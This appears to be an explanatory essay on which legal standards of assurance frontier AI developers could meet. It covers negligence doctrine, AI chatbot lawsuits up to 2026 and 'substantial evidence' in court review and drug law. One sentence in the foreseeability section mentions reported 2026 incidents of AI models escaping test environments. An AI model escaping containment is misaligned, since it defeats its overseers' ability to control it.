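# Reasonable care, reasonable assurance, substantial evidence and demonstrated safety: which legal standards frontier AI developers could meet, and whether wording makes a mandate a ban

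## What a legal standard of assurance asks for

A standard of assurance is a legal test of how carefully the developer of a dangerous technology must act, or how convincingly it must show safety, to comply with the law. Four such tests recur in American law. Under *reasonable care*, the ordinary test of negligence, a developer must take the care that a reasonable person would take in the circumstances. *Reasonable assurance of adequate protection* is the finding that US nuclear regulators make before they license a reactor, and it does not require zero risk. When a court reviews a finding, *substantial evidence* means evidence that a reasonable mind might accept as enough to support it; in US drug law, the same term means evidence from well-controlled studies that a drug works. *Demonstrated safety* covers any rule under which a regulator withholds permission until someone has shown that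 the product or activity is safe.

Since 2024, legislators have had to choose among such tests for artificial intelligence. Their bills cover frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and identify them by computing power, cost or revenue. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, according to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024). Such bills are meant to prevent "critical harm", and each sets its own threshold for it. SB 1047's examples were mass casualties from a weapon of mass destruction and more than $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

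Some critics of these bills argue that strict enough wording turns a safety mandate into a ban. Another view is that the wording matters less than the procedure around it, the burden of proof and who makes the decision. Judging between these views requires knowing what a legal standard contains besides its best-known phrase.

### The parts of a standard

Any standard of assurance has six parts:

- the claim that someone must establish, which may be that the developer acted carefully, that the risk is acceptable, or that the system is safe;
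- the confidence that the decision-maker must have in that claim;
- the burden of proof, which settles who loses when the evidence is inconclusive;
- the timing, meaning whether the question comes up before release or only afterwards;
- the decision-maker, who may be a jury, a judge, an agency or the company itself;
- the closeness with which courts review the decision.

Several of these parts appear in one sentence of the benzene case, *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute*, a 1980 U.S. Supreme Court decision. Benzene, an ingredient of fuels and solvents, causes leukemia at high exposures. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the permitted concentration in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. It had no empirical evidence of leukemia at 10 parts per million. It relied on a general policy for carcinogens, under which it presumed that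 no exposure was safe unless someone clearly proved otherwise and set the lowest limit industry could feasibly meet.

The Court struck down the new limit. Justice Stevens, writing on this point for three of the nine justices, said that the agency had to show "on the basis of substantial evidence" that it was "at least more likely than not" that long-term exposure at the old limit posed "a significant risk" to health. "Substantial evidence" describes the quality of the evidence and what a reviewing court will look for. "More likely than not" is a degree of confidence, and "significant risk" is the claim to be shown, including a level of danger. A lawmaker could change any one of these without changing the others.

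The sentence also put the burden of proof on the agency. Stevens noted that Congress had done the opposite for pesticides by requiring manufacturers to establish the continued safety of their products. If the industry had carried a similar burden here, the limited evidence on low exposures could have counted against it.

A rule for ties shows most simply how the burden of proof affects outcomes. In a 1994 opinion, Justice O'Connor described the Labor Department's "true doubt" rule for certain injured workers' claims, under which the worker won when the evidence was evenly balanced. The rule determined who lost when the available knowledge could not settle a claim, without adding to that knowledge. Knowledge of a new technology is limited, and where the evidence on catastrophic harm is inconclusive in both directions, a legislature may change more outcomes by moving the burden from the regulator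 to the developer than by changing the adjective before "assurance".

Stevens wrote that judges should give OSHA some leeway when it makes findings "on the frontiers of scientific knowledge". The agency may err on the side of overprotection as long as reputable scientific thought supports its assumptions. A developer who loses before an agency with that much leeway will have trouble winning in court, even if many experts would have decided differently.

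### Degrees of proof

American courts use three main standards of proof, which the U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Addington v. Texas* (1979), a case about a man whom the state wanted to confine indefinitely in a mental hospital. The Court said that a standard of proof sets how confident the person deciding should be, and so divides the risk of a mistake between the two sides.

In an ordinary lawsuit over money, the claimant must prove the case by a *preponderance of the evidence*. The Congressional Research Service's *Standards of Proof in Federal Criminal Law* (2026) puts this at any probability above 50 percent, so the parties share the risk of error about equally. *Clear and convincing evidence* must show that a fact is highly probable, and courts require it where more than money is at stake, as in deportation cases and some fraud cases. *Beyond a reasonable doubt* is the criminal standard,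 under which jurors must be firmly convinced of guilt. Society bears almost all the risk of error under this standard and accepts that some guilty people will go free, but even this standard does not require absolute or mathematical certainty.

Judges attach fairly stable probabilities to standards of proof. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016), published in *Judicature*, a journal for judges, surveyed 124 judges, nearly all from state trial courts. On average, they put preponderance of the evidence at 54.4 percent, clear and convincing evidence at 73.4 percent, and proof beyond a reasonable doubt at 90.1 percent. The sample is not representative, because it was drawn from judges who happened to be attending training conferences, but two earlier surveys of judges had also put reasonable doubt at around 90 percent.

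It is less clear whether the phrases change decisions. In one mock-jury experiment reviewed in *Legal Standards By The Numbers*, the psychologists Kagehiro and Stanton found that changing the legal definition of the burden of proof had no effect on verdicts. When they stated the burden as 51, 71 or 91 percent instead, the higher figures produced more acquittals. Other experimenters found that different definitions of reasonable doubt did influence jurors. The justices in *Addington* conceded that the "catchwords" may not make much difference in a given case, but held that the choice still matters, partly for what it symbolizes. Engineers at a licensing agency, who work with written guidance and can send an application back with questions, may respond to wording quite differently from jurors and judges.

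### Proof and tolerated risk

The degree of proof is how sure the decision-maker must be, which is separate from the tolerated risk, or how much danger may remain once the decision-maker is sure. A company could prove by a mere preponderance of the evidence that its product's yearly risk of disaster is below one in a million. It could also prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the risk is below one in ten, but that would not be enough to call the product safe.

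*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) separates the level of risk that is tolerated from the developer's confidence that its system meets that level. A safety case is a document in which a developer sets out its reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The paper's illustrative sketch sets the tolerated risk at a chance below one in ten million per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths, and lists the developer's confidence as a separate entry.

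Lowering the tolerated risk can also require far more additional evidence than raising the degree of proof. Suppose a developer could test for some failure in repeated, independent trials, and never saw it happen. If it began with no other information, about 700 clean trials would make it 50 percent confident that the failure rate is below one in a thousand, and about 2,300 would make it 90 percent confident. For a rate below one in a million, the figures are roughly 700,000 and 2.3 million. Going from a bare preponderance to something like the criminal standard therefore takes a little more than three times as many trials, while lowering the tolerated risk a thousandfold takes a thousand times as many. Nobody can run trials of a catastrophe, so these numbers only illustrate proportions. But if developers cannot satisfy a law, the level of risk it tolerates seems a more likely reason than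 the degree of proof it requires.

A strict risk limit can allow far more risk than it states if the law requires only weak proof of compliance. Suppose the limit is a one-in-a-million chance of disaster per year. A regulator is 51 percent sure that a system's risk is at that limit, and thinks that otherwise it is one in a thousand. This meets the preponderance test, but the overall yearly chance of disaster, averaged over both possibilities, is about one in 2,000, nearly 500 times the limit.

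How large a risk is and how much risk to accept are also questions that different people should answer. In the benzene case, Stevens wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water is plainly not significant, while a reasonable person might well act on a one-in-a-thousand chance that regularly inhaling gasoline vapors will kill. He left the agency to judge the risks in between. He also agreed with the dissent that the size of a risk is a question of fact, for which the agency needs substantial evidence, whereas calling that risk "significant" is largely a policy judgment. More testing can narrow the dispute over size, but it can't settle how many expected deaths a legislature should accept. If a statute uses only the word "safe," whoever applies it must make that choice.

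### The four standards side by side

The table sets out the usual form of each standard. A particular statute can depart from it in any row.

| | Reasonable care | Reasonable assurance of adequate protection | Substantial evidence | Demonstrated safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The developer acted as a reasonable person would | Protection is adequate; some risk may remain | Court review: the record supports the agency's finding. Drug law: the drug works | The product or activity is safe, as the statute defines it |
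| Confidence | Preponderance: a lack of care is more likely than not | "Reasonable assurance", with no fixed percentage | Court review: what a reasonable mind might accept. Drug law: well-controlled studies | Varies by statute |
| Burden of proof | The injured person or the government that sues | The license applicant | Court review: the agency needs support in its record. Drug law: the manufacturer | The party that wants permission |
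| Timing | Usually after harm | Before the reactor operates | Court review: after the agency acts. Drug law: before sale | Before release or use |
| Decision-maker | Judge or jury | Nuclear regulator | Court review: a court. Drug law: the Food and Drug Administration | Usually an agency |
| Court review | Appeal courts seldom reopen a jury's findings of fact | Deferential on technical questions | Court review: the phrase is itself the test. Drug law: deferential on the science | Varies; often deferential on technical questions |

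The columns can't be ranked on a single scale from lenient to strict, because they measure different things. Reasonable care concerns conduct, so a developer that took every sensible precaution can defeat a negligence claim even if its model contributed to a disaster. Reasonable assurance and demonstrated safety concern outcomes, and good conduct is at most evidence of those. Buhl and colleagues make the same distinction for safety cases, which must argue that the system is safe enough, not just that the developer tested it with the best available techniques.

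In judicial review, "substantial evidence" is a test of whether a claim has enough support, and it can apply to almost any claim. In the benzene case it applied to a finding of danger, which made it an obstacle for the regulator. In drug law the phrase applies to effectiveness, not safety. A bill that required "substantial evidence" from AI developers without saying what the evidence must show would omit its most important requirement.

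The strictest-sounding standard does not always produce the harshest law. A rule requiring demonstrated safety could burden a developer less, if it defined "safe" generously and required only modest evidence, than a negligence rule that let a jury award more in damages than the company is worth after a single catastrophe.

### When a mandate amounts to a ban

A de facto ban is a rule that forbids nothing by name but sets a condition that no regulated party can currently meet. The argument that a safety standard has this effect is that it permits an activity only after a showing that no one can make, so the activity stops.

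Each step can fail. An ordinary negligence rule requires no permission, so the argument fails at the first step, although fear of liability may still discourage a company. The last step can fail because the law may attach a consequence other than a ban to a missing proof. OSHA believed that no one could demonstrate an absolutely safe level of exposure to benzene, yet its policy let refineries stay open and required them to reduce exposure as far as was feasible.

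This worry is older than AI. When Congress debated the workplace safety law in 1970, Senator Dominick objected to a draft that called for the standard which "most adequately and feasibly assures" that no employee suffers harm. He feared that officials might read it as an order to "ban all occupations in which there remains some risk of injury". His amendment moved the qualifier, so the law now calls for the standard that most adequately assures this "to the extent feasible". The amendment kept the demanding goal but changed the limit on how far officials could go in pursuing it.

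Much of the disagreement about AI bills comes from the word "cannot", which has three readings.

A standard may require a showing that no evidence could ever establish, such as proof that a system carries no risk at all or that every possible use of a general-purpose model is harmless. Brookings accepted that such confidence is "virtually impossible" but denied that SB 1047 had ever required it. Courts tend to avoid imposing impossible standards when they have a choice. In *Addington*, the U.S. Supreme Court declined to require proof beyond a reasonable doubt, partly because psychiatric diagnosis is so uncertain that a state might never be able to meet that burden. It required clear and convincing evidence instead. In the benzene case, four of the Court's justices held that "safe" does not mean "risk-free".

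The showing may instead be impossible today because the methods do not exist yet, even though the condition makes sense and someone may eventually meet it. Buhl and colleagues took roughly this view of future AI systems in 2024. They thought developers could argue that the models of that time were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, but they wrote that no one yet knew how to reliably assure the safety of systems with significantly more dangerous capabilities. A law that required assurance anyway would work like a moratorium of unknown length on the most capable systems, while weaker ones could go ahead.

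Finally, the showing may be possible but too costly for some developers. A test program that would bankrupt a start-up may be a minor expense for a company that spends billions on computing. A rule that only the largest developers can afford to satisfy reduces the number of competitors without ending frontier AI development. Justice Powell, who cast one of the votes against the benzene limit, would have required the agency to show that the economic effects of its rule were reasonably related to its expected benefits. Under that test, a regulator could answer a developer's objection to cost by pointing to the size of the harm the rule is meant to prevent.

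## Reasonable care: negligence law from the nineteenth century to lawsuits against AI companies

Negligence law already requires frontier developers to take reasonable care. Negligence is a tort, a wrong for which the injured person can sue for compensation, and it covers any activity that poses a foreseeable risk of injury to others. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* describes negligence as the only sort of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law. When amendments to SB 1047 adopted "reasonable care" in August 2024, Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* described it as the most common standard in tort liability.

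### The reasonable person and the careless industry

In *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), an English court decided that good intentions are no defense to negligence. Menlove had built a haystack near the edge of his land, close to Vaughan's cottages. Damp hay can heat up until it ignites, and over several weeks people warned Menlove that his stack was dangerous. He said he would chance it. The stack caught fire and the cottages burned down. Menlove's lawyers argued that the jury should have asked only whether he had acted honestly and to the best of his own judgment, since he should not have to pay for a lack of intelligence. The judges answered that such a rule would vary with every defendant. They continued to require the caution that a person of ordinary prudence would have shown.

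An AI company's sincere belief that its model is safe is therefore a weak defense against a negligence claim. Jurors would ask whether a prudent developer, given the same warnings, would have shared that belief. Courts expect more from people with special skills, such as doctors, whom they compare with competent members of the profession. Ramakrishnan cites proposals by the law professors Chinmayi Sharma and Bryan Choi to hold AI developers to such a professional standard. One difficulty is that frontier developers are still inventing their practices, so courts would not have long-established ones to compare them with, as they do for doctors.

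Following the practices of one's industry is not a complete defense either. In March 1928, two tugs towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast ran into a gale off New Jersey, and two of the barges sank. The tugs had no working radio receivers, which would have let the captains hear the weather warnings and take shelter. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand of the federal appeals court in New York still held the tugs at fault. He wrote that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt new and available devices, and that courts must ultimately decide what care requires.

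Custom is therefore evidence of reasonable care but does not define it. This matters in an industry with few leading companies. Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, observes that OpenAI essentially sets its own industry standard and so will probably always meet it, while smaller companies may struggle to keep up. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, a plaintiff could respond that the leading company had also left out a cheap, available safeguard.

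Published standards have a similar role. A plaintiff can use a developer's safety policy to show which precautions the company thought practical. Under a rule called negligence per se, breaking a safety statute can prove a lack of care toward the people the statute protects. Obeying the statute usually helps a defendant but does not prove that the defendant was careful enough.

### Learned Hand's comparison

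Hand gave the test a more exact form in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York Harbor, drifted into a tanker and sunk after the tanker's propeller made a hole in its hull. The barge's attendant had been away for 21 hours. If he had been aboard, he could have called for help in time to save it. To decide whether the barge's owner was partly at fault, Hand compared three quantities: the probability that the barge would break away (*P*), the size of the resulting loss (*L*) and the burden of taking adequate precautions (*B*). The owner was careless if

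*B* < *P* × *L*.

Hand did not put numbers on any of them. He concluded that in a crowded wartime harbor it was fair to require an attendant during the working day.

When a precaution reduces a risk without removing it, what matters is how much it lowers the probability of harm. Suppose a safeguard costs $2 million and the harm would be $500 million, the amount that SB 1047 used for cyberattacks. Reasonable care requires the safeguard if it lowers the probability of the harm by more than 1 in 250, the point at which the expected saving equals the cost. A reduction of 1 in 100 saves an expected $5 million, which is enough, but a reduction of 1 in 10,000 saves only $50,000.

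Nobody has measured that reduction for a catastrophe involving a frontier model. A developer can test how often a safeguard blocks dangerous requests. To turn that rate into a probability of disaster, it would also need to know how often capable attackers will try, how often they would succeed with the model's help, and how often they would have succeeded without it. If three such quantities are each uncertain by a factor of five in either direction, their product could be wrong by a factor of 125, more than the gap between the two answers above.

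The burden of proof complicates the calculation further. Suppose jurors think there is a 40 percent chance that the safeguard cuts the risk by 1 in 100, and a 60 percent chance that it cuts it by only 1 in 10,000. The expected saving is about $2.03 million, slightly more than the safeguard costs. But the plaintiff has to prove carelessness by a preponderance of the evidence. If jurors thought this required them to choose the likelier estimate first, they would choose the lower one and find for the developer. In practice, judges rarely give jurors the formula, and usually ask them what a reasonably careful person would have done.

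Very large losses change the result. If the potential harm is $500 billion, lowering its probability by even 1 in 10,000 is worth $50 million, so reasonable care would require many safeguards whose effect is too small to measure. But *B* includes the burden on the public when a safeguard blocks useful medical or security research, as well as the developer's own spending. Ramakrishnan sees courts' ability to consider such benefits to others as an advantage of negligence over stricter forms of liability.

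Frontier developers are best able to narrow the estimates, but Ramakrishnan warns that the prospect of liability discourages them from investigating and disclosing new risks, because what they find could become evidence against them. He finds this especially worrying because society relies so heavily on these companies to discover the risks. He concludes that regulation before release is urgently needed alongside liability afterwards.

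### What the injured person must prove

To win a negligence case, a plaintiff must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, that the defendant breached it by acting carelessly, that the breach caused the harm, and that the law compensates that kind of harm.

A duty of care is usually easy to establish when the injury is physical. Ramakrishnan notes that negligence law imposes a duty for purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. A cyberattack that cost businesses $500 million in lost trade, without damaging property or hurting anyone, might therefore count as a critical harm under an AI bill and still leave most victims without a negligence claim. Ramakrishnan proposes that courts widen the duty to cover models whose behavior would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it.

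Foreseeability limits liability to the kinds of harm that a reasonable developer would have anticipated. Warnings make it easier to prove that a harm was foreseeable, as they did against Menlove. In *Doe v. OpenAI*, described on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), the plaintiff says she gave OpenAI the name of a user who was generating false clinical-style reports about her and sending them to her family and colleagues. She says this broke OpenAI's usage policies and that the company did nothing. Other plaintiffs could argue that the 2026 incidents in which AI models reportedly escaped from test environments put the whole industry on notice.

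AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, make foreseeability harder to judge. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, argue that a system's autonomy can hide the human choices behind a harm, and that courts should look at observable features of the system. They would treat its safety architecture as an indication of how much care its makers took. A 2025 California statute, cited by Ramakrishnan, bars defendants from avoiding civil liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously.

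To prove causation, the plaintiff must show that the harm would not have happened without the developer's carelessness, and that the connection between them is close enough for the law to hold the developer responsible. The plaintiff may be unable to show the first if a terrorist could have found the same instructions in a library or obtained them from another company's model. A user's deliberate crime can break the connection, unless the danger of that crime was what made the developer's conduct careless.

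To prove breach, a plaintiff will usually point to a precaution that the developer did not take. Ramakrishnan describes several: testing what a model can do and tends to do, training it to behave more safely, monitoring its use, suspending dangerous users, releasing it first to trusted groups, and protecting it from theft. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, can no longer monitor or correct the copies that others download. But publishing weights also lets outside researchers examine the model, so it is not always careless.

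Most of the evidence about a developer's precautions is in its own files. Ramakrishnan expects that plaintiffs harmed by egregious behavior, such as a chatbot encouraging a child to commit suicide, will usually find enough evidence to reach a jury. But the expense and uncertainty of doing so may reduce settlements or discourage people from suing. He proposes that when a model has clearly malfunctioned, a jury should be able to find the developer careless on that basis alone. He also describes a stronger version, which would keep the phrase "reasonable care" but shift the burden of proof, so that after a clear malfunction the developer would have to prove it had been careful.

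### When care is no defense

Under *strict liability*, a defendant must pay for the harm that certain activities cause, however careful it was. English judges applied this rule in *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868), in which water from a mill owner's new reservoir flooded a neighbor's mine. American courts apply it to activities such as blasting with explosives. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American tort law, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common use.

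Frontier AI does not clearly meet these conditions. Millions of people use chatbots, but only a few companies train the most capable models, so whether the activity is in common use depends on whether a court considers using models or training them. On the first condition, a developer that opposes a strict safety law by saying nobody can assure the safety of a powerful model, however careful its maker, is close to admitting that reasonable care leaves a serious risk. Even if that argument helps the company oppose a licensing bill, it may hurt the company's defense in a lawsuit.

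Ramakrishnan cites Renee Henson and Gabriel Weil among the scholars who favor strict liability for AI. He objects that developers would have to pay for misuse of their models while much of the benefit went to others, so they might withhold useful capabilities. He also cites Matthew Scherer's proposal to ordinarily apply strict liability to AI that a specialist agency has not certified as safe. A company could still release an uncertified model, but it could not defend itself by showing that it had been careful.

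Products liability is a separate body of law for people injured by defective goods. Parts of it are strict, so a plaintiff suing an AI company may be able to show that a chatbot was defective without proving that its maker was careless. Ramakrishnan writes that no state court has clearly resolved whether software is a product or a service. Even if it is a product, products liability would not cover some of the dangers that worry legislators concerned with frontier AI, such as the theft of a model or an accident with a model that a company uses only internally.

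### Rulings on AI developers up to late 2026

Most of the American rulings so far concern chatbot conversations, and most came before anyone had tested the evidence. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had formed an attachment to a chatbot on the Character.AI app. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in Orlando, Florida, refused to dismiss most of the mother's claims. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks only whether they would support a legal claim. Conway treated the app as a product for claims about its design rather than the ideas expressed in it. She dismissed the claims against Google's parent company and the claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress, as the advocacy group Transparency Coalition reported in *In early ruling, federal judge defines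 Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech*. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle this case and four related ones, so no jury decided whether anyone had been careless.

*Raine v. OpenAI* has not reached a ruling of that kind. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025, sued in San Francisco that August. *Raine v. OpenAI, First Amended Complaint* includes claims for strict products liability and negligence, each for defective design and failure to warn. On strict liability, the parents argue that ChatGPT did not perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026).

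On February 3, 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of the California Superior Court ordered *Raine* and similar suits to proceed together in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The order covered twelve cases, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), and did not decide who was right. By July there were about two dozen suits. Plaintiffs' lawyers told the court there could soon be 50 or more, as Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*.

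A federal ruling on April 13, 2026, was also procedural. The case concerned Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT encouraged his delusions. His estate sued in federal court and his mother's estate sued in state court. OpenAI argued that the federal case should not proceed alongside the state one. Judge Richard Seeborg disagreed, because whether the chatbot caused the mother's death and whether it caused the son's are different questions, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

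Suits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University concern a developer's responsibility for a user's violent crime, the issue closest to those in a frontier AI bill. OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It also told the federal court that chatbot makers are not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). In November it asked the court to dismiss the amended claims (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). A ruling on these defense arguments would show how far foreseeability extends to crimes by strangers.

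A Georgia court examined the evidence more fully in a defamation case. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit, and it falsely said that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist soon realized that this was wrong. In May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment, deciding the case without a trial because the undisputed evidence left Walters no way to win. *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) describes three independent grounds for the ruling: a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, and he had not shown any damages that he could recover.

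On fault, Cason found that OpenAI had "exercised reasonable care", citing its "industry-leading" efforts to reduce errors and its repeated warnings to users (quoted in Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response*). The finding is a limited guide to other cases because Walters offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done and did not rebut the company's expert. He also admitted that he had suffered no actual damages. A plaintiff with a serious injury and a good expert could use *The T.J. Hooper* to argue that being ahead of competitors is not enough.

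In another defamation case, Robby Starbuck, a conservative commentator, alleges that Google's AI falsely accused him of crimes including sexual assault. A Delaware judge let the suit continue, but at that stage Delaware law requires only that the alleged facts be conceivable, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Commentator Robby Starbuck's Lawsuit Alleging Google AI Had Defamed Him* (2026) explains. The ruling is therefore little evidence of whether Google was careless.

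### Whether negligence can work as a ban

Negligence law is usually thought unable to amount to a ban, because it requires no permission to train or release a model. Critics answer that it could still act as one in practice. If a jury looking back after a disaster could call any release careless, a cautious company might never release anything.

Walters' lawyer made almost this argument. According to the ABA Journal, he said a "prudent man" would not "unleash" on the public a system that makes up false statements about people. Cason rejected it. In the passage Goldman quotes, she reasoned that such a rule would make any developer operating a large language model liable for every mistake, however much care it took. She held that this would be strict liability, not negligence. Her decision does not bind courts elsewhere, but it fits a standard based on a developer's conduct.

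The critics have a better case when Hand's formula is applied to very large potential harms. If the precaution is holding back a model whose release would bring $1 billion in benefits, the formula could never require it to prevent a $500 million harm, even a certain one. For a possible harm of $500 billion, a probability above 1 in 500 would be enough. A jury could therefore find the release itself negligent when the potential loss is vastly greater than the benefit, and frontier bills are aimed at losses of that size. But the plaintiff would still have to prove the probability and causation, and a verdict about one model would not forbid the release of another with better safeguards.

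Liability can also drive companies out of a market without any prohibition. The U.S. Supreme Court recounted an example in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011). Lawsuits over the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough rose from nine in total between 1978 and 1981 to more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American manufacturers left the market, and the third estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales. In 1986 Congress created a compensation program that took most such claims out of the ordinary courts. If insurers refused to cover catastrophic AI harm, a small developer might also leave the market.

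The comparison with vaccine makers is weaker for the largest AI companies. Negligence law does not require a developer to buy insurance, so a rich company can carry the risk itself. Its shareholders also cannot lose more than their investment. If a company worth $50 billion causes $500 billion in damage, they bear at most a tenth of the loss, and the victims or the public bear the rest. For the worst disasters, liability is therefore more likely to deter developers too little than too much. The vaccine makers faced steady claims that were large compared with their sales, which is a stronger reason to leave a business than a remote chance of bankruptcy. OpenAI has kept offering ChatGPT as the lawsuits against it multiply.

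A court order could stop development more directly than damages. In late 2026 a group of nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to block the development of products such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude under California's law on unfair business practices, according to Știrile ProTV's *Marile companii de IA, date în judecată*, a Romanian news report that draws on Reuters. Florida had asked a court in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside supervision, and that request was still pending. In October eight states sued OpenAI, seeking financial penalties and a ban on developing self-improving AI unless the company can guarantee that such models respect human values. Such an order would require demonstrated safety before development, a standard that no legislature had written into law.

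## Substantial evidence: one phrase with two meanings

A legislature that wants evidence before release, but not a guarantee, could ask developers for "substantial evidence" that their models meet some requirement. The phrase has two legal meanings, which require very different amounts of evidence. When judges review an agency's findings, one expert's testimony can be enough, while drug law usually requires studies on hundreds or thousands of patients.

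### How courts review an agency's findings

The National Labor Relations Board decides whether employers have treated workers and unions unfairly. A 1935 labor law made its findings of fact conclusive if "supported by evidence". The U.S. Supreme Court read "evidence" to mean substantial evidence, and in *Consolidated Edison v. NLRB* (1938) Chief Justice Hughes gave the "reasonable mind" definition that courts still use, adding that a "mere scintilla" is not enough. In *NLRB v. Columbian Enameling & Stamping Co.* (1939), the Court said evidence is substantial if, in a jury trial, a judge would have to let the jury decide the question.

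The definition did not settle how much of the record judges had to consider. Some courts looked only at the evidence for the agency's finding and upheld it if there was enough, however much evidence there was against it. The Court ended this practice in *Universal Camera Corp. v. National Labor Relations Board* (1951). A company had fired an employee who testified against it at a Board hearing. The examiner who heard the witnesses recommended dismissing the complaint, but the Board overruled him and ordered the company to rehire the employee. Learned Hand, the judge in *The T.J. Hooper* and *Carroll Towing*, upheld the order and thought he could not consider the examiner's disagreement. The Supreme Court told his court to look again at the whole record, including the examiner's report and any other evidence against the Board. Hand then read the same testimony differently and refused to enforce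 the order.

Congress had prompted this change. In 1947 the House passed a bill that would also have let judges set aside findings against the "manifest weight of the evidence". The final law kept "substantial evidence" and added "on the record considered as a whole". Justice Frankfurter, who wrote the *Universal Camera* opinion, doubted that any new formula would have been more precise. He wrote that there are "no talismanic words that can avoid the process of judgment". His remark supports the view that wording matters less than who applies it, but the fired employee lost his case because of the added words.

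The threshold is still low. Michael Biestek, a former construction worker, applied for disability benefits, and an expert testified that the country had 240,000 bench assembler jobs and 120,000 sorter jobs that he could still do. She based these numbers partly on her own surveys, which she declined to show his lawyer. In *Biestek v. Berryhill* (2019), six of the nine justices held that her refusal did not automatically disqualify her testimony. Justice Kagan wrote that "whatever the meaning of 'substantial' in other contexts", the threshold "is not high". Pierce (2019) warned in *Is the Court Encouraging Agencies to Rely on Junk Science?* that agencies could easily read the decision as an invitation to do so.

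An AI regulator could use *Biestek* to defend a decision that relied on confidential tests. Testers have good reason, for example, to withhold the details of experiments on biological weapons. But Kagan added that withholding data may count against an expert whose testimony is already doubtful.

### Opposite findings on the same evidence

In *Perales* (1971), another disability case, several doctors had examined the claimant and reported that he was not disabled, but his own doctor testified that he was. The Supreme Court held that the written reports were substantial evidence for denying benefits, even though the doctors who wrote them never testified. If the agency had believed the claimant's doctor, the same record would have supported the opposite finding.

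The same thing could easily happen with AI. Suppose an agency must decide whether a model would give an amateur real help in making a biological weapon. In one study, amateurs who use the model do no better in the laboratory than amateurs with only an internet connection. But a panel of virologists reads the model's answers and concludes that the answers would get a beginner past the steps where most beginners fail. The agency could reasonably rely on the study and license the model, or rely on the panel and refuse. A court would probably uphold either decision if the agency explained why it gave the other evidence less weight.

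Evidence can be substantial even when it is evenly balanced. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court in the South, once held that if the facts equally supported two explanations for a firing, there was no substantial evidence that the employer had broken the law. It dropped that view in *National Labor Relations Board v. Walton Manufacturing Company*. The agency normally has to believe that a fact is more likely than not, while the court asks only whether a reasonable agency could have believed it. In court review, "substantial evidence" therefore favors whichever side won before the agency, which would help a developer that already had a license.

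### Proof that a drug works

Congress gave the phrase its other meaning in 1962. Since 1938, drug companies had had to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it, but not evidence that it worked. The 1962 amendments followed the thalidomide disaster, in which a sedative caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States. Although the disaster concerned safety, the amendments also required proof of effectiveness.

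Under 21 U.S.C. § 355(d), the FDA must refuse to approve a drug that lacks substantial evidence of effectiveness. Mondaq's *FDA Emphasizes Totality-of-the-evidence Approach In Revised "substantial Evidence" Draft Guidance* (2026) quotes the statutory definition, which requires "adequate and well-controlled investigations, including clinical investigations" by qualified experts. The investigations must allow such experts to conclude "fairly and responsibly" that the drug will have the effect its label claims when used as the label directs.

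Part of this resembles the courts' test. Asking whether an expert could "fairly and responsibly" reach a conclusion is much like asking whether a reasonable mind might accept it, and neither test requires every expert to agree. The tests differ mainly in the kind of evidence that counts. In *Biestek*, one witness's description of surveys that nobody else had seen was potentially enough, but that kind of evidence would not be enough to sell a drug. FDA regulations require a study to compare the drug with something else, such as a placebo, and to use reliable measurements and methods that limit bias.

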